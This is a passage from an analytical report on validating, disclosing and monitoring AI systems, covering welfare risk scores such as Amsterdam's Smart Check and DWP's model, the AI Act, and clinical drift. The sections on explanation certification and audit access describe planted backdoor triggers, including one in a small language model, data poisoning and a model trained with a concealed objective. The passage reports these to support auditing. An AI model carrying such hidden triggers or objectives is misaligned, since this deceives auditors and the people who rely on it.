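Amsterdam tried to correct its model by reweighting the training data. Among applications that had warranted investigation, developers gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. This weakens the link between nationality and being labelled as warranting investigation, including any indirect link through characteristics such as the number of addresses.

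Originally, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as other people. After reweighting, the two groups had nearly the same false positive share. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the city had not considered in its bias analysis. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

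### The live pilot and the decision to stop

The city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The direction of the bias also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

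The account on Amsterdam's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot's design makes this disagreement hard to settle. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no current results for comparison. The magazine feature, however, describes people reviewing the same applications in parallel.

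The extra investigations probably occurred because the threshold suited training data in which half the cases were suspicious. Such a threshold flags too many people when few cases are suspicious, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but it may partly be due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six. A pilot would need about 6,400 applications, four times as many as Amsterdam had, for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

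Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure it would prevent unwanted discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not definitely rule it out, but wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, now says the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applications again.

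Some critics had objected before there were any results. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the experiment. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, warned that equal treatment by nationality could hide unequal treatment of groups such as women with a migration background. His other doubt, which no pilot could resolve, was whether a government may judge people by patterns in past behaviour at all.

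Others think the city avoided the harder question of what to do about its caseworkers' bias. Its tests had shown that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged some groups more often, in their case women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that returning to the caseworkers meant choosing a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why AI should meet a higher standard than people whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

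Berkers and Chen are right that a city choosing between a model and existing practice should compare the model with that practice. But a model can perform better than a poor process and still be unacceptable, and Smart Check had not clearly performed better. The city was justified in stopping the pilot, but it still had to address the bias among its caseworkers. By June 2025 it had postponed its promised report on that bias several times.

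### Systems that agencies used without adequate validation

The Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" for childcare benefits in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how the model used self-learning elements to build profiles of applicants who were supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate information. It treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of why the model had selected them. The authorities often demanded repayment of the whole benefit for a small mistake.

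Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The model did not cause all of this, since officials also targeted families through investigations of childcare agencies. But checking a random sample of applications would have shown whether high scores indicated more errors, and comparing citizens with non-citizens would have shown which group was falsely accused more often.

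Much simpler software can discriminate for years without anyone noticing. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student grants agency gave students risk scores based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report that the scoring indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. The system scored more than 350,000 students, and in 2024 the government announced €61 million in compensation.

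Agencies often lack the data on ethnicity or origin needed to test for discrimination. An earlier audit of the grants system had used group totals from the national statistics office. Holstege and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need such data. It divides students into clusters, looks for clusters with unusually high flag rates, and checks on separate data whether the difference could be due to chance. The method identified a cluster with many vocational students who lived near their parents, which matched the disadvantage the earlier audit had found. It can show an auditor where to look, but people still have to judge whether the difference is discrimination.

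Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used no AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. The program averaged the A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have concealed A$13,000. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips several years old.

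The program did the division correctly, so verification would have found no fault. A comparison with payslips would have shown how often the average misstated people's earnings. But even a low error rate would not have made the debts lawful, because the law based entitlement on what people actually earned each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people.

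*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites the failure of another system, SyRI, which the Dutch government used to identify possible welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the human right to privacy. The audit also notes that there are few independent evaluations of the systems public agencies actually use.

### Two recent tests in public agencies

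The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to pick out suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP published its first detailed fairness analysis in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Two good features of the test are that staff also receive a random sample of requests the model rated low-risk, and that they don't know whether the model selected a case. DWP found the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as a random sample.

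The results for different groups were less reassuring. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to have their request flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flags were only 0.58 times as likely to be right. Non-UK nationals were flagged 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and their flags were about equally likely to be right. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, was therefore about the same for both nationalities, but non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly flagged under Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share.

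DWP decided to retrain the model, but concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, because the department had enough data on only one of the nine legally protected characteristics, age. The financial benefit is also modest. In a letter to Parliament, DWP put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests.

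The IMA, a UK body that monitors the rights of EU citizens, closed its own inquiry in August 2026. It accepted the safeguards partly because classified information showed that nationality was not a risk factor in the model (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). This is limited reassurance, since Smart Check and the Dutch student grants system did not use nationality either.

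The most favourable evidence comes from child protection in a US county, where teams of social workers decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions but remained free to ignore it.

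When teams could see the score, children's hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower than in the control group, although teams investigated the same overall share of reports. This evidence is unusually strong because hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. The outcome measure therefore avoids the selective-labels problem, even though the model was trained on past foster care decisions.

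The trial took place in one county, with support from the tool's developers. Gaps in harm between ethnic and income groups appeared to narrow, but the changes were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children in the sample were Black. The result also applies only to teams that used the score alongside their own judgement. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse alone, but they could not test this directly because people were involved in every decision.

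### A pilot protocol

Government rules often require agencies to test such systems but leave the design of the test to them. For a welfare risk score, a sound pilot could proceed as follows:

1. Obtain a legal opinion on the data, the calculation and what happens to people after a flag. Record overpayments, suspected intent and official mistakes as separate outcomes.
2. Run the model silently on current applications, and set the threshold from these results instead of from the training data.
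3. Assign new applications at random to screening by the model or by caseworkers. Investigate a random sample of unflagged applications in both groups, and don't tell investigators why they received a case.
4. Define success in advance, for example as finding at least as many wrong claims with 20% fewer investigations. Choose the fairness measure, and calculate how many applications each group needs.
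5. Fix the stopping rules. The agency might stop at once if anyone loses money without a human decision. At scheduled reviews, it might stop if one group's false positive share is more than 1.25 times another's and chance is an unlikely explanation. DWP uses 1.25 as its threshold for a "notable" disparity. The rules should also specify what happens if the result is inconclusive, such as one extension to a stated size.
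6. Keep paying people during an investigation where the law allows it. Explain afterwards why the agency selected them, and let them appeal to someone who has not seen the score. Count every overturned decision as an error, but don't treat a low number of appeals as proof of accuracy, because many people never appeal.
7. Name the person who will decide whether to deploy the model, and publish the results whatever the decision.

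A pilot that ends in a decision not to deploy should count as successful if the evidence supports that decision. Rotterdam stopped developing an improved version of its welfare model because it could not rule out bias, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a consultancy contract. The total is less than 1% of the compensation for the student grants system. An agency will find it easier to stop if it leaves the expected savings out of its budget until the pilot ends.

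## What transparency adds to the evidence, and where it conflicts with robustness

Disclosure determined who could examine the evidence about the Amsterdam and Universal Credit models, but it made neither model more accurate. Amsterdam officials ran the journalists' tests on the city's own records, so outsiders could challenge the city's account of its welfare model. The British inquiry into the Universal Credit model relied partly on classified information, so nobody outside the inquiry can repeat the check.

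### Four audiences

| Audience | What they receive | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor, such as a notified body | Technical documentation of the design, data and tests | Do the tests support the written claim? | Whether the reported results are true, unless the assessor repeats some tests |
| Deployer, such as a clinic | Instructions with the intended use, expected accuracy and known limits | Does the evidence apply to our patients and equipment? | How well the system will work at this clinic |
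| Affected person, such as a claimant | An explanation of the decision and the system's part in it | Did the agency use correct facts about me? | How often the system is wrong about other people |
| Auditor | Access to the model, through queries or to its internals | Does the system behave as the file describes, including in conditions the provider didn't test? | What happens to people after the output |

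An explanation can expose an error that no average would reveal. For example, a claimant might learn from a letter that the agency counted a partner who moved out last year. But the agency could not use such letters, however many it sent, to work out how many improper claims its score had missed.

### Articles 11 to 13 and their link to Article 15

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the technical file required by Article 11 must contain, including the system's intended purpose and version, the origin of the data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The file must also give the expected accuracy for the specific groups on whom deployers will use the system. The public has no general right to see the file. Mukundan and colleagues point to a related duty in Article 10, which requires providers to examine their assumptions about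 what the data measure. The developers of the US health algorithm, for example, would have had to examine the assumption that a patient's costs represent the patient's needs.

Article 12 requires automatic logs. If an essay marker's log records the version, mark and confidence for every script, an exam board that discovers a fault can find all the affected students. The log doesn't contain the right marks, so the board would have to re-mark a sample to calculate a failure rate.

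Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system under Article 15, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change those levels.

Suppose the instructions for a retinal tool report 98% robustness. A clinic can't use this figure unless it knows what the testers changed, by how much, at which operating threshold, and which photographs still caused failures. Suppose the provider then discloses all of that, and the 98% applies only to mild blur on one camera. A clinic with another camera now knows that the evidence doesn't cover its camera, but it still can't rely on the tool. Disclosure under Article 13 makes the figure interpretable, but the tool must also perform as Article 15 requires.

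Providers also have an incentive not to look for problems, because a provider that never tests its tool on people with cataracts has no known failure to report. The word "foreseeable" partly reduces this incentive, since any eye doctor could foresee that cataracts blur photographs.

For most uses listed in Annex III, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them. A student or benefit claimant could use this right, but a patient screened by the retinal tool could not, because that tool is high-risk through product law rather than Annex III. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but need not give an error rate.

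### Why an explanation is not proof of reliability

Even a formula that everyone can read may mislead. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts students' performance from an entrance test and treats the prediction as a measure of their potential. Students from better schools tend to score higher on the test and also do better at university for other reasons. If the model leaves out school quality, the weight on the test score absorbs part of its effect:

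b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

Here X₁ is the test score, X₂ is school quality, β₁ and β₂ are their weights in a model that includes both, and b₁ is the weight on the test score when X₂ is missing. Suppose β₁ is 0.5, β₂ is 2, and each extra test point is associated with an extra 0.1 units of school quality. The published weight, b₁, is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, of which 0.2 reflects school quality. The calculation is transparent and the predictions may be accurate, but an admissions officer who reads the whole 0.7 as ability would underrate students from low-quality schools.

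An explanation of a neural network's output may also fail to describe what the network computed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. Some methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, which left it unable to recognise anything.

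Evidence that explanations help users catch errors is weak. In a 2023 randomised study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when highlighted images were added as explanations. The difference of about 2 points could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

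More detail about how a model works can even make its errors harder to notice. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were less able to correct its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information. Explanations seem more useful to developers, who have time to compare hundreds of them and look for suspicious patterns, than to a doctor treating one patient.

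### Certifying explanations as well as predictions

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) argues that assessors need to examine how a model reaches its predictions as well as the predictions themselves. The proof uses two models that differ only in how they treat a feature absent from the test data.

Suppose two retinal tools calculate the same score, except that the second adds 8 points if a photograph has a small logo in the corner. No test photograph has one, so the tools give identical answers throughout the test. Testers therefore can't distinguish them by accuracy, calibration, conformal coverage (how often the set of answers includes the right one) or anything else calculated from those answers. If a camera maker later adds a logo to every picture, the second tool will start flagging healthy people. Anyone who had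 inspected the tool's weights could have seen that it adds points for the logo.

In the researchers' numerical version, with 12 ordinary inputs and one dormant one, the two models made identical predictions on the test data. When the dormant input became active, the second model's accuracy fell from 82% to 41%. The argument also holds approximately if the feature is merely very rare in the test data.

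The paper distinguishes two properties of an explanation. Fidelity is how well it reflects what the model computed. A tester can check this by deleting the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the score changes as expected. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input or the conditions change slightly. The experiments mostly track a single quantity, the drift S between a model's current profile of weights, φ, and a reference profile, φ₀:

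S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

For example, an essay marker might give length a weight of 0.6 and structure a weight of 0.8, then reverse those weights after retraining. The cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so S is 0.04, within the researchers' limit of 0.20. If retraining had moved all the weight to length, S would be 0.40 and the marker would fail. The researchers define measured fidelity as 1 − S, so in these experiments fidelity and stability are the same measurement. A marker that relied only on length both before and after retraining would have an S of 0, because S measures how much a model's reasons change, not whether the original reasons were good.

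Most of the experiments used models that predict which social media posts will spread widely. The coverage target was 90%, and the researchers accepted 88%.

| What changed | Coverage | Drift S (limit 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram posts about war became four months newer | Fell from 93% in January to 82% in May | Little change |
| Training set shrank from 4,000 posts to 300 | Still 91% | Rose from 0.13 to 0.33 |
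| Researchers removed the smallest 70% of the model's weights | 88%, a pass | 0.26, a fail |
| An attacker planted a rare cue in the training posts | About 90% throughout | Rose from 0.10 to 0.18 |

A second dataset, of Reddit posts about climate, gave similar results for ageing and small training sets. These results support the view that the two measures detect different problems. For example, a vendor that compresses its model to fit a cheaper device might preserve the model's coverage but change how it reaches its answers.

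The attack is weaker evidence for the certificate. When the cue was in 80% of the training posts that had spread widely, the attacker could add it to other posts and make the model misjudge 88% of them, compared with 28% before. Accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89%, so someone watching accuracy alone would have been reassured. S rose with the attack's success, but at 0.18 it was still under the limit, so the captured model would have passed.

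The method also failed to detect an attack on a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A trigger phrase planted in a fifth of one class of training examples worked 99% of the time, while coverage stayed at 88% to 90%. The explanations didn't reveal the trigger either, because the researchers calculated them on texts without it. Even without an attack, S was at or above the limit. Shakhovska and colleagues present this as a boundary of their method. The theorem gives assessors a good reason to look inside a model, but S isn't ready to be a pass mark for medical or educational language models.

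### What auditors can find with different levels of access

The theorem applies to measures calculated on a fixed set of test data. An auditor who can submit new inputs could expose the second retinal tool at once by adding a logo to a few photographs, but would first have to know to try a logo. If a trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000³, or a trillion, possibilities. Trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take almost 32 years.

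| Access | What an auditor can find | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Failure rates, gaps between groups, sensitivity to blur or rewording | Rare triggers, test cases that leaked into training |
| Queries and the model's internals | Also the changes to an input that do most damage, features with unexpected weight, and whether the tested model is the one on sale | Poor labels, leaked test cases, some deliberately hidden triggers |
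| Internals, training data and development records | Also leaks, labelling errors and unfavourable results that the provider left out | Effects on people once the system is in use |

In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. One team's failure is very little evidence about the limits of query access, and the training data may have helped the other three more than the internals did.

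Access to a model's internals is sometimes necessary for finding a planted flaw, but not always sufficient. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious developer can hide a trigger in some kinds of model so well that no practical test will find it, even if the tester has the complete model and training data.

Ordinary faults are usually easier to find. The comparison of seven retinal algorithms and the test of Epic's sepsis model needed only the models' outputs and a good reference standard. A hospital with a limited budget should probably spend it on a larger test before paying for an inspection of the weights.

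The AI Act also lets notified bodies inspect the trained model only as a last resort. This works better for finding ordinary faults than hidden triggers, because an assessor has no obvious reason to ask for more access when the system passes every test.

### Where disclosure conflicts with robustness

**People can game published rules.** If a welfare agency publishes its whole formula, claimants learn which answers lower their score. Suppose the system flags 160 of 200 claimants who file improper claims, and half of those 160 then learn how to avoid a flag. Sensitivity drops from 80% to 40%, but tests run before publication still show 80%.

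The agency can publish the characteristics it uses, the error rates and the fairness results, and show the exact weights and threshold only to auditors. It should also keep investigating a random sample of unflagged claims, because claimants cannot game a random draw. A rise in improper claims in that sample would be a warning. If the score is a simple weighted sum and each explanation letter lists the exact points for each characteristic, a few claimants who compare letters could reconstruct the formula. Giving the main reasons without the points avoids most of this risk, but makes it harder for claimants to contest a particular weight.

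An exam board has less reason to keep its marking criteria secret, since a student who learns to argue better has done what the board wanted. Publishing the criteria is harmful mainly when a system relies on something, such as essay length, that is easier to fake than the quality it is supposed to measure.

**Released test data can leak into training.** Suppose a chatbot fails on 4% of questions it hasn't seen before, but has memorised the answers to half of a public 300-question test. It will fail on about 6 questions instead of 12, so its failure rate will appear to be 2%. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by writing new questions that closely resembled those in a popular school mathematics benchmark. Some language models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while the leading models showed little sign of the problem.

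A sealed test set prevents leaks, but it also keeps outsiders from finding faulty questions, like the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues had to exclude. An independent body could hold the set, publish sample questions, and release the rest once it retires them. Before the test, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. The provider should submit the model to this body, or run it where the provider can't keep the questions, because ordinary queries would send every question to the provider's servers.

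**Model details help attackers.** Keeping an image classifier's weights secret makes attacks harder but gives only limited protection. Without access to an online classifier's weights, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues (2017) queried it, trained an imitation of it and altered images to fool the imitation. The original classifier misclassified 84% of those images. A provider can reasonably keep its weights from the public, but its robustness tests should assume that an attacker has them or a good imitation of the model.

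Trade secrets can prevent independent checks of a system. Houston's school district evaluated teachers using statistical scores from the software company SAS, and could dismiss those with low scores. SAS kept its method secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to continue because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

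Confidential access is usually the best compromise. The AI Act requires authorities and notified bodies to protect the trade secrets they see. For models available only through an online service, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits on the vendor's premises, depositing the weights with a third party, or secure enclaves (protected hardware where an auditor can test the model without copying it). The auditor should still be free to publish failure rates and the limits of the access. If the vendor can veto unfavourable results, a hospital cannot tell whether an audit found no problems or the vendor suppressed them.

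### The US label for predictive tools

Since January 2025, federally certified health record software in the US has had to provide a kind of label for its predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. ONC (2024), the federal office for health information technology, introduced this requirement in its HTI-1 rule. The requirement applies to tools that developers supply as part of the certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The label covers the intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog article, counts 31 items, including who paid for the tool.

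ONC proposed abolishing the label in December 2025 and adopted the final rule, HTI-5, in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, developers' duties to provide the label and to apply risk management to these tools both end on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 proposed in ONC's original summary, but it still drops the label.

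ONC justified the removal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the label, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule already address the safety of algorithms. Most commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the label's main readers are the hospital committees that buy and monitor software, not bedside clinicians.

The commenters have the better argument. A committee that knew Epic had trained its first sepsis model on billing codes could have questioned the accuracy figures before installing the model. Much decision support software falls outside FDA review, so that review can't replace the label. Still, the label set no minimum performance, and developers wrote it themselves. Hospitals can require the same 31 items by contract, though this will be easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital.

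Records of actual decisions can reveal things that a label doesn't. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This shows how much patients depend on clinicians' review, but it isn't a failure rate, since the system may be designed to pass doubtful requests to people.

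### The UK's transparency standard

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. A short part for general readers explains what a tool does and why. A longer part covers the owner, human oversight, data, model performance and risks. In February 2024 the government required central departments to use the standard for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly.

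Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records as of January 2025. The compliance rate can't be calculated even with an up-to-date count, because nobody has published a complete list of the tools that should have a record. Departments may also withhold details on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law, such as protecting the detection of crime. That is a reasonable ground for withholding a fraud model's exact threshold, but a poor reason to conceal that the model exists or how often it is wrong.

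A department can fill in the performance field with a general description, so a published record doesn't show that anyone has tested the tool adequately. The standard is most useful as a starting point for journalists, auditors and claimants who want to know which tests to ask for.

### Openness about the standards themselves

Since the AI Act leaves so much to harmonised standards, the people who write them will help decide what counts as adequate robustness. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025), a civil society organisation complained that the standards bodies need not disclose who works on the AI standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) confirms that current projects are confidential.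 Yet the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Ombudsman noted in a letter to the Commission.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it and is working to involve civil society more. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised her request for more openness from the standards bodies. Her suggestions are not binding on the Commission.

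Confidential meetings may help engineers from competing companies speak frankly. But without attributing remarks to individuals, a committee could still publish its reasons for choosing one image-quality test over another, so that patients' groups can understand the choice.

### A one-page disclosure

The example below gives invented results for the invented retinal tool. The provider could publish it because it contains no weights or test photographs, but the assessor would need confidential access to the individual test results to check it. The intervals are at 95% confidence, and those for the main results allow for a correlation of 0.02 between patients at the same clinic.

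| Item | What the provider discloses | How the assessor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 3.2, with its fixed threshold and the software's digital fingerprint | Compare the fingerprint with that of the installed copy |
| Claim | Misses at most 15% of people with the disease and wrongly flags at most 17.5% of the others | Compare it with the plan the provider dated before the test |
| Tested domain | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, at US primary care clinics with one camera model | Compare with the patient records, and try photographs from another camera |
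| Sample | 4,000 people at 40 clinics, 400 of them with the disease, none in the training data | Search the training data for the same patients |
| Reference standard | Majority grade of three readers who did not know the tool's result | Have other experts, with depth scans, review a random sample, including cases where the tool and readers agreed |
| Main results | Flagged 360 of 400 people with the disease (90%, interval 86–93%) and left 3,240 of 3,600 others unflagged (90%, interval 88–92%) | Recalculate from the individual results |
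| No result | 120 people, 12 of them with the disease, all counted as flagged | Compare the count with the automatic logs |
| Weakest group | Found 26 of 40 people with both the disease and cataracts (65%, interval 48–79%) | Recalculate for every group that the claim covers |
| Robustness | Found 340 of the same 400 people after testers added a stated level of blur, a loss of 5 points (interval 2–8) | Apply the same blur to sealed photographs |
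| Independence | Who chose the cases, ran the test and paid for it, and what access they had | Read the contracts and ask the testers |

The overall results support the provider's claim, but among people with cataracts, the tool missed 35% of those who had the disease. An assessor who saw only the overall results would probably approve the tool for everyone. With the full results, the assessor can require the provider to exclude people with cataracts from the intended use, and clinics can send these patients directly to a specialist.

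## Monitoring after approval and deciding when a certificate lapses

The retinal tool's disclosure page describes how version 3.2 performed on 4,000 people at 40 clinics during the test. Two years later the software may be unchanged, but some clinics will have new cameras or older patients, and busy staff may have stopped retaking blurred photographs. Nobody can tell from the old result whether the tool still finds 90% of people with the disease.

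### Why test results age

Researchers call such changes "drift". *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift from concept drift. Dataset drift is a change in the inputs, as when a laboratory buys instruments that give slightly different readings. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. For example, if a government raises the income limit for a benefit, a claim that was improper last year may be proper this year, even though the form looks the same.

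Users also change their behaviour. Clinicians who have seen a tool get a hundred cases right may check the next one less carefully, and students learn what earns high marks from an automated essay marker. A supplier may also replace the language model behind a chatbot. *Validation is not enough* argues that clinical use rarely preserves the conditions of the validation study, even if that study took place at another hospital.

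Performance does not inevitably decline over time. Vela and colleagues found that it did in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this figure as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

Mia, a commercial mammography tool, is a well-documented case of sudden decline. Researchers ran it on images from about 56,000 past screenings in north-east Scotland. Mia did not change during that period, but four of the five mammography machines received a software update, on different dates. Mia would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the updates and 24% to 39% afterwards. The radiologists who read the images first recalled about 3% to 8% throughout, so a change in the women is unlikely to explain the increase.

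The study was retrospective, so the jump affected no patients. Mia could still recognise cancers, but its threshold no longer suited the images. With a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, it would have recalled 13% of women and found 91% of the cancers detected at screening.

Patients can change just as abruptly. *Emerging algorithmic bias* cites a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, after which the hospital temporarily disabled it.

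### When a system alters its own evidence

A system that works well can appear to get worse. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without an alert. The tool flags 80 of them, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of those. The hospital's records then show 60 cases, of which the tool flagged 40. Its apparent sensitivity is 67% instead of 80%, and the 40 patients whose sepsis was prevented look like false alarms. If the provider retrains the tool on these records, it may stop flagging such patients.

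A system's output can also prompt actions that seem to confirm it. A sepsis alert can lead to tests that seem to confirm the alert, and a district's high score can lead to extra welfare investigations that seem to confirm the score. A hospital can reduce these distortions by recording what staff did after each alert and by keeping results for comparison from a period when the system ran without showing staff its alerts. Withholding alerts for a small random group of patients gives the cleanest comparison, but doctors can justify this only while they are unsure whether the alerts help.

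### A monitoring plan

For the retinal tool, a plan could have seven steps:

1. **Record a baseline** during silent running or the first weeks of use. Compare later results with this baseline as well as with the previous month, because a slow decline may never cause a large monthly change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of US veterans' healthcare, similarly measures gradual change before the pandemic separately from the pandemic's effects.
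2. **Check inputs every week.** Count unusable photographs and missing data, and note changes in camera model and patients' ages.
3. **Check outputs every week.** Count how many people the tool flags, and how many get no result, at each clinic and in each important group.
4. **Log overrides and complaints as they occur.** *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* includes override rates and response times among its indicators. A fall in overrides may mean that the tool has improved or that nobody is checking it.
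5. **Verify outcomes over the following months.** Obtain the specialist's findings for flagged people, and give the reference test to a random sample of the others.
6. **Set a warning limit and a stop limit for each signal.** A result beyond the warning limit starts an investigation, and one beyond the stop limit suspends the tool.
7. **Find the cause before changing the tool.** Retraining will not fix a dirty lens. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating all the tests from before deployment once developers have refined a model.

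### Setting alarm limits

Suppose a network of clinics screens 250 people a week, 2% of whom have the disease. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the tool flags about 29 people a week. Chance alone makes this number vary with a standard deviation of about 5. If the network sets its stop limits three standard deviations from the average, it will suspend the tool after any week in which fewer than 14 or more than 44 people are flagged. A threefold jump like Mia's would exceed the upper limit in the first week.

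A rise from 29 to 34 flags a week would go unnoticed for about eight months on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, one of the methods listed in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, is better at finding small, lasting changes. Each week the network adds the number of flags above 31.5 to a running total, or subtracts the shortfall, but never lets the total fall below zero:

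new total = max(0, old total + flags this week − 31.5)

Counts of 34, 36, 30 and 35 give totals of 2.5, 7, 5.5 and 9. With an alarm at 25, the chart would detect the rise to 34 after about ten weeks on average. A second chart can track falls in the same way.

Frequent checks need strict limits on false alarms. If a hospital runs a monthly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. Staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

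### How many verified cases a decline requires

None of these early signals measures sensitivity, which requires people whose true condition is known. Suppose the network wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people with the disease that it needs is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05)² ≈ 252

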